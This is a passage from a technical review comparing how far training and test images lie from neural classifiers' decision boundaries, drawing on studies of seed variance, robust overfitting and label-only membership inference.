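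Retraining the network adds a further source of variation. Training begins from random parameters, which a number called the seed determines. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small convolutional MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. All reached about the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then used α,β-CROWN to find the share of 100 test images that it could prove safe within five minutes:

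| ε | Mean share proved safe | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation is large partly because the profile is steep here. The mean share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε, so 28.9 points correspond to a shift of only about 0.001 in the critical perturbations, though that is still about 14% of their typical size. Some of the variation may also come from the five-minute limit, if the verifier needs longer for some networks than for others.

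When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the seeds that gave more robust networks on one half tended to do so on the other. The correlation between the ten networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.966 at each ε. This is reassuring for a comparison within one network, because a seed that raises robustness on training images would probably raise it on test images too, leaving the difference between them largely unchanged.

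When the networks classified photographs of the Martian surface by whether they showed frost, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Seed effects may therefore cancel less well on other data. Le and Cao verified only test images, so we can't estimate from their results how much the difference between training and test images varies from seed to seed. We can't estimate this from the 12 MNIST networks either, because Bosman and colleagues did not train several copies of each architecture.

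### How to show that two profiles match

A larger sample alone doesn't solve the problem. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out that a non-significant result may only mean that a test has low power, while with enough data almost any difference becomes significant, however small. They recommend equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin θ:

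distance between F_train and F_new ≥ θ.

Rejecting this hypothesis is positive evidence that the profiles match to within θ. A test at the 5% level would produce a false match at most 5% of the time. A study that is too small will usually fail to show equivalence, so a lack of data no longer looks like a match.

The simplest version uses two one-sided tests of the mean critical perturbation. One checks whether the mean for training images exceeds the mean for test images by less than θ, and the other checks whether the test-image mean exceeds the training-image mean by less than θ. The profiles count as equivalent in their means if both tests are significant, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference in means lies between −θ and θ.

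The published figures allow this calculation for the five networks whose standard deviations are known, assuming that test images vary as much as training images:

| Network | Training mean minus test mean | 90% confidence interval | Upper limit as a share of the test mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu_9_200 | 0.005 | −0.0040 to 0.0140 | 21% |
| net_256x4 | 0.005 | −0.0032 to 0.0132 | 20% |
| net_256x6 | 0.007 | −0.0012 to 0.0152 | 24% |
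| nn | 0.003 | −0.0028 to 0.0088 | 33% |
| net_256x2 | 0.003 | −0.0005 to 0.0065 | 19% |

None of the five would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10% of the test mean. The data are compatible with no training advantage at all, but also with one of about 20%. For nn, even 30% is possible. (The published means are rounded, so the last digits are approximate.)

A full comparison should cover the whole curves as well as the means. Liu and Gandy describe tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure uses a function k that scores how similar two values are. With x and x′ for random training values and y and y′ for random test values, its square is

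average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows when values resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. A version of the test based on a normal approximation can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. Another version, based on resampling, controls this error better but needs larger samples. A margin in these units is hard to translate into robustness, so for most purposes a limit on the KS distance is clearer, because it directly limits the robust generalisation gap at every ε.

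A new comparison of training and test images could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the tolerable gap before measuring.** It should be small enough that ignoring it would not change any decision about the network. For example, a developer might accept a gap of up to ten percentage points in robust accuracy at any ε. Liu and Gandy suggest a way to derive the margin from the smallest difference that the test can detect with a given power, but with 97 images this would produce a very generous margin.
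2. **Calculate the number of images.** With the formula from Underwood and Paillusson, showing that the gap is below ten points everywhere takes about 1,500 images per set for an 80% chance of success, even if the true curves are identical.
3. **Draw the images at random.** Take equal numbers from each class, and record how many the network misclassifies in each set.
4. **Run the equivalence test.** Add the margin of error to the observed KS distance. If the total is below the tolerable gap, the profiles are equivalent by this standard.
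5. **Report the gap with a confidence band.** Plot robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images at every ε, with the band around it.
6. **Repeat the comparison with other seeds** if the conclusion is meant to apply to a training method, and count each network as one observation.

The wider the band, the larger the gap a study could have missed. With 97 images per set, the band is about ±0.14 for each profile and, by the formula from Underwood and Paillusson, ±0.23 for the difference between them. With 1,000 images per set, the band for the difference narrows to ±0.07. Bosman, Münz and colleagues obtained non-significant results for relu_4_1024 and net_256x4 with about 1,000 images per set, which limits the true gap for those two networks to about 14 percentage points. With 97 images per set, a non-significant result could miss a true gap of more than 40 points.

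Showing equivalence in the mean can take fewer images, depending on the true difference. With a margin of 0.006, about 10% of the mean, and a standard deviation of 0.036, a study needs roughly 620 images per set if the true difference is zero. It needs about 4,000 per set if the true difference is 0.004, the average in the published data. At the average of 1.9 hours per image, verifying the 8,000 images in both sets would take more than a year and a half for one network. The network net_256x2 needs much less computation because its critical perturbations vary less and each image takes only about 15 minutes. If its true difference is zero, about 330 images per set would be enough for a margin of 10%, and verifying them would take roughly a week.

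## How far apart are the profiles when adversarial training overfits?

In at least one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the KS distance between the training and test profiles was about 0.43 or more. This is a lower bound because it comes from robust accuracies at a single ε. Researchers who study robust overfitting usually attack training and test images at one perturbation size and compare the shares the network still classifies correctly, which gives one point on each curve.

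### From robust accuracy to a KS distance

Since the KS distance D is the largest robust generalisation gap at any ε, it can't be smaller than the gap measured at one. However, these studies count misclassified images as failures, while Bosman and colleagues drop them. Dividing robust accuracy over all images, A, by ordinary accuracy, a, converts from the first approach to the second, so

D ≥ |A_train/a_train − A_test/a_test|.

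The CIFAR-10 network from Schmidt and colleagues, a large convolutional network of the wide residual type, is an extreme case. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, the best published result in 2018, but about 50 points lower than on training images. The curves are therefore about 0.50 apart if images misclassified even without an attack count as failures. The network's ordinary test accuracy was 87%, so 0.47/0.87 = 54% of the correctly classified test images survived the attack, compared with at least 97% of the correctly classified training images. The curves are therefore still about 0.43 apart when the misclassified images are excluded.

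About 30 correctly classified images per set would give a KS test an 80% chance of detecting this gap. With 97 per set, as in the MNIST comparison, the test would detect it almost every time.

Strictly, the bound applies only to profiles measured with the same attack, which may miss more adversarial examples near training images than near test images. The curves could also be farther apart at an ε other than the one measured. In this example, the gap is only 10 to 13 points without any perturbation, then widens, and closes once ε is so large that no image in either set is robust.

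### Test robustness can fall while training continues

A gap could arise because robustness improves faster on training images than on test images, or because robustness on test images gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the second can happen. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, using PGD at an l∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). They divided the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

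Robust error on the test images, the share that the network misclassified under attack, was lowest shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, at 43.2%, and rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period, robust error on the training images kept falling, though Rice and colleagues plot it without stating the final value. The robust generalisation gap therefore grew by more than eight points after the best epoch. Ordinary test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who monitored only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem.

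The same thing happened on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the l∞ results. Its last two columns divide robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy to show how the profile of the correctly classified test images changed:

| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Correctly classified test images that survive, best epoch | The same, end of training |
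|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 68% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 66% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 53% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 59% | 29% |

Leaving out misclassified images therefore doesn't hide robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 it makes the decline slightly larger, about 10 points instead of 8.2. The ImageNet result is less clear-cut. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, and its ordinary error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so some of the decline reflects the network getting worse in general.

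Robust overfitting also occurred with l2 perturbations, although robust error rose less on the three datasets of small images, by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100. Other training methods also overfit. On CIFAR-10 in the l∞ norm, robust test error rose from 53.7% to 59.8% with FGSM and from 45.0% to 50.6% with TRADES.

Adversarial training can overfit without a sudden drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started with a lower rate, robust test error began to rise before the first drop. Smoother schedules on CIFAR-10 also led to overfitting, and their best epochs were worse than the best epoch with the sudden drop.

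These results concern robust accuracy at one ε, but *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also follows groups of test images as ε increases. One group consists of images that the network classified correctly under attack at its most robust epoch but misclassified under attack at the last. The final network still classified most of them correctly without a perturbation, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as ε grew. Some fall is inevitable, since the group contains only images misclassified under attack. The high accuracy at ε = 0 is more informative because it means that the critical perturbations of most of these images shrank without reaching zero, so these images stay in the test profile and shift it towards smaller values.

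### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. To avoid using the test set for this choice, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation when training a smaller residual network, PreActResNet-18. The selected network had a robust test error of 46.9%, almost as good as the 46.7% from the epoch that did best on the test set.

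Early stopping also brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, a newer method. TRADES had reported a robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over PGD training. With early stopping, PGD training reached 43.2%.

Common remedies for ordinary overfitting worked less well. At the end of training, the robust test error of PreActResNet-18 was 48.8% with cutout, which masks part of each training image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images. An l1 penalty on large parameters gave 53.0%. Stronger penalties brought the training and test curves together, but only by making the network less robust on test images.

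Early stopping prevents the later decline in test robustness but doesn't make the profiles match. It picks the epoch with the best test robustness, and the network may already be considerably more robust on training images by then.

### How the training radius matters

Robust overfitting depends strongly on the size of the perturbations used in training. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven l∞ radii from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at its own radius. They found no robust overfitting at small radii and pronounced overfitting at large ones. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) also found strong overfitting at 8/255 and only slight overfitting at 2/255.

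This may be partly because robust accuracy at a very small ε is close to ordinary accuracy, which usually doesn't fall late in training. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, ordinary accuracy improved slightly.

Above 8/255, the decline in percentage points becomes smaller again. Wei and colleagues report these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training radius | Best epoch | Last epoch | Decline | Decline as a share of the best value |
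|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 points | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 points | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 10% |

They interpret this as weaker overfitting. But networks trained at a larger radius have less robust accuracy to lose, and all three networks lost about the same proportion of theirs.

Wei and colleagues explain robust overfitting in terms of cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for instance, help a network distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features and more on features specific to one class. According to this explanation, the network then becomes less robust on test images, where the shared features would still have helped.

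To test the idea, they measured how similar the network's features for different classes were when it classified attacked test images. At a radius of 8/255, the similarity score fell from 25.6 at the best epoch to 9.0 at the last, while at 2/255 it differed little between the two epochs. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish the cause. The score also can't determine robustness alone. At epoch 10 it was 16.7 and robust accuracy was 36.9%, while the last epoch had a much lower score but a higher robust accuracy, 42.5%.

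An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that robust overfitting depends on which examples the model trains on. At a radius of 8/255, the overfitting disappeared when they left out examples that had a low loss even under attack, but remained when they left out high-loss examples instead. Discarding the low-loss examples would shrink the training set, so they recommend keeping them and raising their loss.

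### Extra data and newer methods

A larger training set should make it harder for a network to become robust only around the images it has seen. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN of different sizes, ordinary test accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, so a dataset that is large enough for ordinary accuracy can still be too small for robust accuracy.

Rice and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled photographs and added them to the CIFAR-10 training data. Severe robust overfitting no longer occurred, and the lowest robust test error was 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for the same architecture without the extra images. However, the error fluctuated by almost ten points between epochs and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, so choosing a good epoch still mattered.

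Recent methods have much smaller gaps than the 50 points of 2018. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* compares eight adversarial training methods on a wide residual network. Without extra data, their gaps ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 8.7 to 19.7 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The next table converts these gaps into KS distances, counting misclassified images as failures. Its last column shows how many images per set would give a KS test an 80% chance of detecting the gap, or fewer if the curves are farther apart at another ε:

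| Network | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | KS distance, at least | Images per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | about 97% | 47% | 0.50 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2026, largest gap | 68.2% | 57.9% | 0.10 | 580 |
| CIFAR-10, 2026, smallest gap | 64.7% | 61.9% | 0.03 | 7,600 |
| ImageNet, 2026, largest gap | 64.2% | 44.5% | 0.20 | 160 |
| ImageNet, 2026, smallest gap | 56.6% | 47.9% | 0.09 | 830 |

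The smaller CIFAR-10 gaps come largely from lower robust accuracy on training images, which fell from about 97% to less than 70%. A shorter training schedule may be one reason. The 2026 networks trained for 100 epochs, and their learning rate first dropped at epoch 80, which left little time for overfitting afterwards. Rice and colleagues noted that a short schedule can work like early stopping.

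Adding 500,000 unlabelled images narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap for six of the same eight methods and widened it for two, one of them from 9.4 to 10.8 points. With the extra data, the gaps ranged from about 2 to 10.8 points. Robust accuracy on test images improved for both methods whose gap grew, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse network.

With 50,000 synthetic images from a generative model, the gaps ranged from 2.1 to 11.3 points for the wide residual network and from 0.7 to 3.0 points for the smaller ResNet-18. Until someone repeats the experiment, these results are weak evidence that larger networks overfit more, because the figures look too regular for separate training runs. For seven of the eight methods, the wide network's robust test accuracy exceeds that of ResNet-18 by exactly 2.50 points.

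Some of the strongest networks in the same comparison used far more synthetic data. One trained on 100 million generated images for 2,000 epochs and reached a robust test accuracy of 62.2% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* does not list this network's robust accuracy on training images, so the gap between its training and test accuracy is unknown. The gap is probably small, because the 50,000 original images are only a tiny part of the training set.

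### Why the MNIST profiles can still match

The large CIFAR-10 gaps do not contradict the results of Bosman and colleagues, whose comparison excluded CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues also found little difference between training and test images.

The training radius alone can't explain the difference between the datasets. Bosman and colleagues used radii of 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031, yet found no significant difference between the profiles. The effect of a perturbation depends on its size relative to the differences between classes. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 removes most of the effect of a shift of 0.3. Rounding works as well on new images as on training images. Schmidt and colleagues found that building a rounding step into an MNIST network gave almost the best robustness known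 at the time for perturbations of 0.1. Colour photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding them would destroy much of the information the network needs.

The networks also differ in how closely they fit their training images. The 12 main MNIST networks were small and had only standard training, so robust overfitting in the usual sense could not occur. The PGD-trained versions of nn and relu_4_1024 misclassified about a fifth of the training images without an attack, so their robust accuracy on these images could not exceed about 80%. The CIFAR-10 network from 2018 reached about 97% on its training images. A larger network can still be more robust on new images. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, its final robust test error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%, although it still overfitted.

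The adversarially trained traffic-sign networks are a closer counterpart, because Bosman and colleagues trained them on colour photographs with a radius of 8/255. However, the measurements were too coarse to show how far apart the training and test profiles are.

Training length is harder to compare. Robust overfitting is a decline in robustness on test images as training continues, but Bosman and colleagues measured each network only once, after training. Their results therefore cannot show whether an adversarially trained network had been more robust at an earlier epoch. Their main text also gives robust accuracy on training images for only two networks, both with standard training.

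The MNIST comparison used only about 97 images per set, so it would usually have missed a gap of three to ten points, the range of gaps for the CIFAR-10 methods in the 2026 comparison. Researchers could compare full profiles where overfitting is known to occur by running an attack-based search on the wide residual networks that Rice and colleagues published.

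## Do ordinarily trained networks keep training images farther from the boundary?

Ordinarily trained networks often place training images farther from the decision boundary than new images, mainly when they classify the training images much more accurately. Most of the evidence comes from privacy research, where attackers use an image's distance to the boundary to guess whether it was in the training set. The difference is smaller in networks that generalise well, and sometimes too small to measure.

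### Distance as a clue to membership

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. A correct guess can reveal something private, such as a person's cancer diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients. Early attacks relied on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples, but many services return only the predicted class.

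Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore replaced confidence with distance to the boundary. They started from logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. With weights w and offset b, its confidence in the first class is σ(w·x + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For an image in that class, the l2 distance to the boundary is

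(w·x + b) / ‖w‖.

In a linear classifier, confidence and distance to the boundary both rise with w·x + b, so they rank the images identically. A deep network is only roughly linear near an image, and its slopes differ from one image to the next. Training can therefore raise the confidence on an image without moving the boundary farther from it, if the slopes near that image also grow.

The attacker can use HopSkipJump to estimate the distance from predicted classes alone. HopSkipJump starts at a point that the network assigns to another class and moves along the boundary towards the image. If the final distance exceeds a threshold τ, the attacker guesses that the image was in the training set. This distance is an upper bound on the image's critical perturbation in the l2 norm, so the attack works only to the extent that the training and test profiles differ.

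### Networks with very small training sets

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently developed a similar attack and measured how much training and test images differ in their distance from the boundary. They trained six convolutional networks, each with a different training set size, on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and photographs of faces. The CIFAR-10 networks, M-0 to M-5, had from 3,000 training images down to 100, compared with 50,000 in the full training set. Each network trained for 200 epochs, long enough to fit such small sets closely.

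The distances differed most clearly in M-5, the CIFAR-10 network trained on 100 images. HopSkipJump needed an average l2 perturbation of 1.0755 to change the class of a training image, but only 0.1102 for a held-out image.

Li and Zhang also used randomised smoothing to compute certified radii, which are lower bounds on an image's distance from the boundary. This method adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. More consistent predictions give a larger radius within which the smoothed classifier's output provably stays the same. The average radius was larger for training images in 23 of the 24 networks. The exception was the face network with the largest training set, where the average was 0.0571 for training images and 0.0607 for held-out ones. Some of the 23 differences were tiny, such as 0.1036 against 0.1032 for one CIFAR-10 network.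 The radii describe the smoothed classifier, whose boundary can differ from that of the original network.

### From an attacker's success to a KS distance

Privacy researchers rarely publish a KS distance, but one can calculate it from an attacker's success. The true-positive rate is the share of training images that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of held-out images that the attacker mistakes for training images. With a threshold τ, these are the shares of each set that lie farther than τ from the boundary:

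true-positive rate = 1 − F_train(τ) and false-positive rate = 1 − F_test(τ).

Subtracting the second from the first gives F_test(τ) − F_train(τ), the vertical gap between the two profiles at τ. The best threshold is where this gap is widest, so

largest (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = maximum over τ of [F_test(τ) − F_train(τ)] = D⁺.

D⁺ is the one-sided KS distance, which counts only gaps where a larger share of training images than test images lies beyond a given distance from the boundary. The ordinary KS distance D is at least as large. If half the images come from each set, the best threshold attacker is right with probability (1 + D⁺)/2. In the toy example with ten images, all five training images lie above a threshold of 0.015, but so do four of the five test images. D⁺ is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the attacker classifies six of the ten images correctly.

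Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the scaled Mann-Whitney statistic U/(nm), which is the probability that a random training image lies farther from the boundary than a random held-out one.

An AUC doesn't determine D⁺, but it does limit it. If the true-positive rate never exceeds the false-positive rate by more than D⁺, the plotted curve misses at least a triangle in the upper left corner with two sides of length 1 − D⁺. The AUC is then at most 1 − (1 − D⁺)²/2, which gives

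D⁺ ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

D⁺ also can't exceed the AUC. For M-1, the CIFAR-10 network with 2,000 training images, Li and Zhang report an AUC of 0.8963 in the l2 norm, which means a random training image was farther from the boundary than a random held-out image about 90% of the time. By the formula, D⁺ is at least 1 − √0.2074 = 0.54, and the AUC caps it at 0.90. If both profiles were bell-shaped and equally wide, D⁺ would be about 0.63, and the best threshold attacker would be right 81% of the time. A KS test with 97 images per set would almost certainly detect this difference.

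An attacker can do better than a single threshold when the profiles differ in spread. Suppose the training images have distances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and the test images have 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09. The best threshold labels all three training images as training, but also two of the test images, for an advantage of 1/3. Guessing "training image" only for distances from 0.04 to 0.06 still identifies every training image but mislabels only one test image, for an advantage of 2/3. The best possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) also uses for the best attack on a single fixed example.

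### How misclassified images inflate the difference

These results can't yet be compared directly with those of Bosman and colleagues, who dropped misclassified images. Li and Zhang used an algorithm that gives such images a distance of zero, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues also set the distance to zero. An overfitted network misclassifies many held-out images and almost no training images, so the zeros mainly lower the held-out average.

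The published results of a much simpler attack show how many zeros there were. This attack guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the network classifies it correctly, so it succeeds only because of the accuracy gap. Its AUC is

1/2 + (training accuracy − held-out accuracy)/2.

For M-5 the AUC was 0.815, which implies an accuracy gap of 63 percentage points. If M-5 classified all its training images correctly, it classified only 37% of held-out images correctly. The held-out average of 0.1102 counts misclassified images as zeros, so the average for correctly classified ones would be 0.1102/0.37 = 0.30. Training images are then 3.6 times as far from the boundary as correctly classified held-out images, compared with almost ten times when the zeros are included.

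The AUC can be corrected in a similar way. If the network classifies every training image correctly and a fraction a of held-out images, then

AUC over all images = (1 − a) + a × AUC over correctly classified images.

For M-2, the CIFAR-10 network with 1,500 training images, the distance attack had an AUC of 0.875 and the simple attack 0.705. The accuracy gap was therefore 41 points, and the AUC for correctly classified images is about 0.79. The same calculation for the corresponding face network also gives 0.79. In both networks, a large difference between training and test images remains after removing the effect of accuracy.

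The certified radii are weaker evidence because the theorem behind them covers only correctly classified images, and Li and Zhang don't explain how they counted the others. If they gave those images a radius of zero, accuracy alone could account for the difference in M-5, where held-out images had half the average radius of training images but only slightly more than a third of the accuracy.

### What happens with more training images

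Xu and Tan (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, measured the effect of misclassified images directly. They ran the distance attack once on random images and once on correctly classified images only. Their CIFAR-10 networks had the same architecture as those of Li and Zhang but larger training sets, so the two studies together show how the difference changes with the amount of data:

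| Training images | Accuracy gap | AUC, all images | AUC, correctly classified images | KS distance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (Li and Zhang) | 41 points | 0.87 | 0.79 (calculated) | 0.35 |
| 5,000 (Xu and Tan) | 28 points | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 (Xu and Tan) | 24 points | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 50,000 (Xu and Tan) | 18 points | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the lower limit on D⁺ applied to the correctly classified images. The correction formula is also accurate here. Applying it to the three all-image AUCs from Xu and Tan gives 0.75, 0.67 and 0.63, each within 0.03 of the measured value.

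More training data reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Even with the full CIFAR-10 training set, the accuracy gap was still 18 points, which is large for CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign networks that Bosman and colleagues tested had similar accuracy gaps. Their non-significant results are compatible with a difference like this one, because for bell-shaped profiles an AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a KS distance of about 0.18, slightly below the significance threshold for 100 images per set.

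HopSkipJump's errors don't explain the difference either. Its result depends on the random image it starts from, and Xu and Tan found that it came within 10% of the shortest known distance for only 107 of 200 images. Their improved version, which starts from one image of each other class and gradually drops the less promising ones, did so for 199. With this version, the AUC for the full CIFAR-10 training set rose slightly, from 0.629 to 0.638.

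A more recent experiment also found differences with full training sets. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, trained four common architectures on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compared 3,000 training images with 3,000 test images, repeatedly drawing new samples. The AUC of the distance attack ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 with HopSkipJump and from 0.66 to 0.76 with PGD. These figures include misclassified images, so accuracy probably accounts for part of the difference. If the accuracy gap was ten points and misclassified images had a distance of zero, an AUC of 0.70 would fall to 0.67. (The introduction of *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* describes training images as closer to the boundary, but the attack and its results rely on the opposite.)

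### Is MNIST different, or only its training set larger?

MNIST digits are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs, and that alone could explain why Bosman and colleagues found matching profiles. Choquette-Choo and colleagues provide a useful test of this because they trained an MNIST network on only 1,000 images. Their distance attack was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the simple attack based on accuracy.

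An accuracy of 57.8% means an advantage of 2 × 0.578 − 1 = 0.156, and the simple attack's 53.2% means an accuracy gap of 0.064. If the network classified all its training images correctly, the profiles of correctly classified images differ at the attacker's threshold by

0.156 − 0.064 × s,

where s is the share of correctly classified test images that lie beyond the threshold. Since s is between 0 and 1, the gap is between 9 and 16 percentage points. Training and test profiles can therefore differ on MNIST too, if the training set is small enough. A study with 97 images per set could easily miss a gap of this size.

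Even this difference disappeared for a well-trained MNIST network. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) tested LeNet, a small convolutional network that classified 99.74% of training images and 99.05% of test images correctly. Among correctly classified images, the mean l2 distance to the boundary was 1.372 for training images and 1.371 for test images, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.45. An attacker using these distances to guess whether an image was in the training set was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

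Rezaei and Liu also found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but those measurements are less trustworthy. Three very different architectures had nearly the same mean distance for training images, between 51.3 and 51.6, and nearly the same spread. Misclassified images were almost as far from the boundary as correctly classified ones, at about 50. This suggests that the figures depend more on the search method than on the networks. The search takes large steps along the gradient and refines only the last one, and Rezaei and Liu warn that a more accurate method might reveal more. The MNIST distances are more credible because misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary there, at about 0.01.

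Bosman and colleagues' published means fit this pattern. Across their 12 MNIST networks with standard training, critical perturbations were on average 0.004 larger for training images than for test images, with a typical standard deviation of 0.03. If the profiles are bell-shaped, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.54 and a KS distance of 0.05. Even if the difference is real, an attacker using the best threshold would correctly tell training images from test images less than 53% of the time. Bosman and colleagues used different norms and methods from the privacy studies, but AUCs and KS distances don't depend on the units of distance.

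### How the distances change during training

If training gradually pushed the boundary away from the training images, their distance to it should grow from epoch to epoch. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) measured this distance throughout training for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary of this simplified network, and repeats until the class changes.

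Mickisch and colleagues found that, with standard training on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch and then fell, for training and test images alike, even while test accuracy was still improving. An MNIST network showed a smaller decline. They report no significant difference between training and test images but don't name a statistical test. With 1,000 images per set, a t-test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one eighth of a standard deviation, so a large gap in the means is unlikely. They also list CIFAR-10 among their datasets, where the privacy studies found a difference, but don't show results for it.

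Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the decline comes partly from the network correcting its errors. The loss is high on misclassified images, so training moves the boundary towards them and then past them. These images are then correctly classified but lie just inside the boundary, which lowers the average distance. Other correctly classified images also tended to get closer to the boundary, so this can't be the whole explanation.

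Training images could still gain distance relative to test images, since both averages can shrink while the training average shrinks less. Li and Zhang trained small networks for 200 epochs on the same few images, whereas Mickisch and colleagues show results for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST and report that the findings held with longer training.

### Comparing an image with itself

Images differ so much in their distance to the boundary that a profile can hide an effect on individual images. In one of the MNIST networks from the 2025 comparison, critical perturbations had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If training had moved the boundary 0.005 farther from every training image, the AUC would be 0.54. The same shift would give an AUC of 0.76 if an attacker knew, to within a standard deviation of 0.005, how far each image would have been from the boundary if the network had not trained on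 it.

Newer attacks are designed to make such a comparison. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, argue that the shortest distance to the boundary is a poor way to tell training images from others because images are so diverse. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses an attack based on their method. The attack moves an image towards a fixed reference point, records the distance at which the predicted class changes, and compares it with the distances for the same image in a set of reference networks.

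Xu and Tan's method takes less computation and needs no other networks. They shift the image by one pixel in each direction, measure how far the shifted copies are from the boundary, and subtract the average from the image's own distance. The copies were not in the training set, so their distances roughly indicate what the image's distance would be if the network had not trained on it. For correctly classified images and the full CIFAR-10 training set, the AUC rose from 0.638 to 0.715. The boundary therefore seems to be farther from training images than from nearly identical copies, an effect only partly visible in the ordinary profile.

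A direct test would be to train many networks, each on a random half of the available images. For each image, the difference in average critical perturbation between networks that trained on it and networks that didn't would measure the effect of training on that image.

Any such effect may be concentrated in a few images. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that outliers, examples far from the centre of their class, are especially easy to identify as training data, even in models that don't overfit. If only 2% of training images moved farther from the boundary, the KS distance could rise by at most 0.02.

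This is also why privacy researchers no longer judge attacks only by their average success. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. For a distance attack, that means setting the threshold so high that only one held-out image in a thousand lies beyond it. In Xu and Tan's full CIFAR-10 experiment, the ordinary distance attack had a true-positive rate of 0% by this measure on correctly classified images, even though the profiles differed with an AUC of 0.63. An attack can therefore be useless for identifying individuals even when the two profiles clearly differ. The measure also covers only the images farthest from the boundary, while robustness depends most on those closest to it.

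### Networks with adversarial training

Adversarial training deliberately pushes the boundary away from training images, so it should make it easier to infer which images were used for training. The review *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models are particularly vulnerable to this kind of inference and leak more as their robustness increases. The attacks it describes mainly use the model's confidence, so this is only indirect evidence about distance to the boundary.

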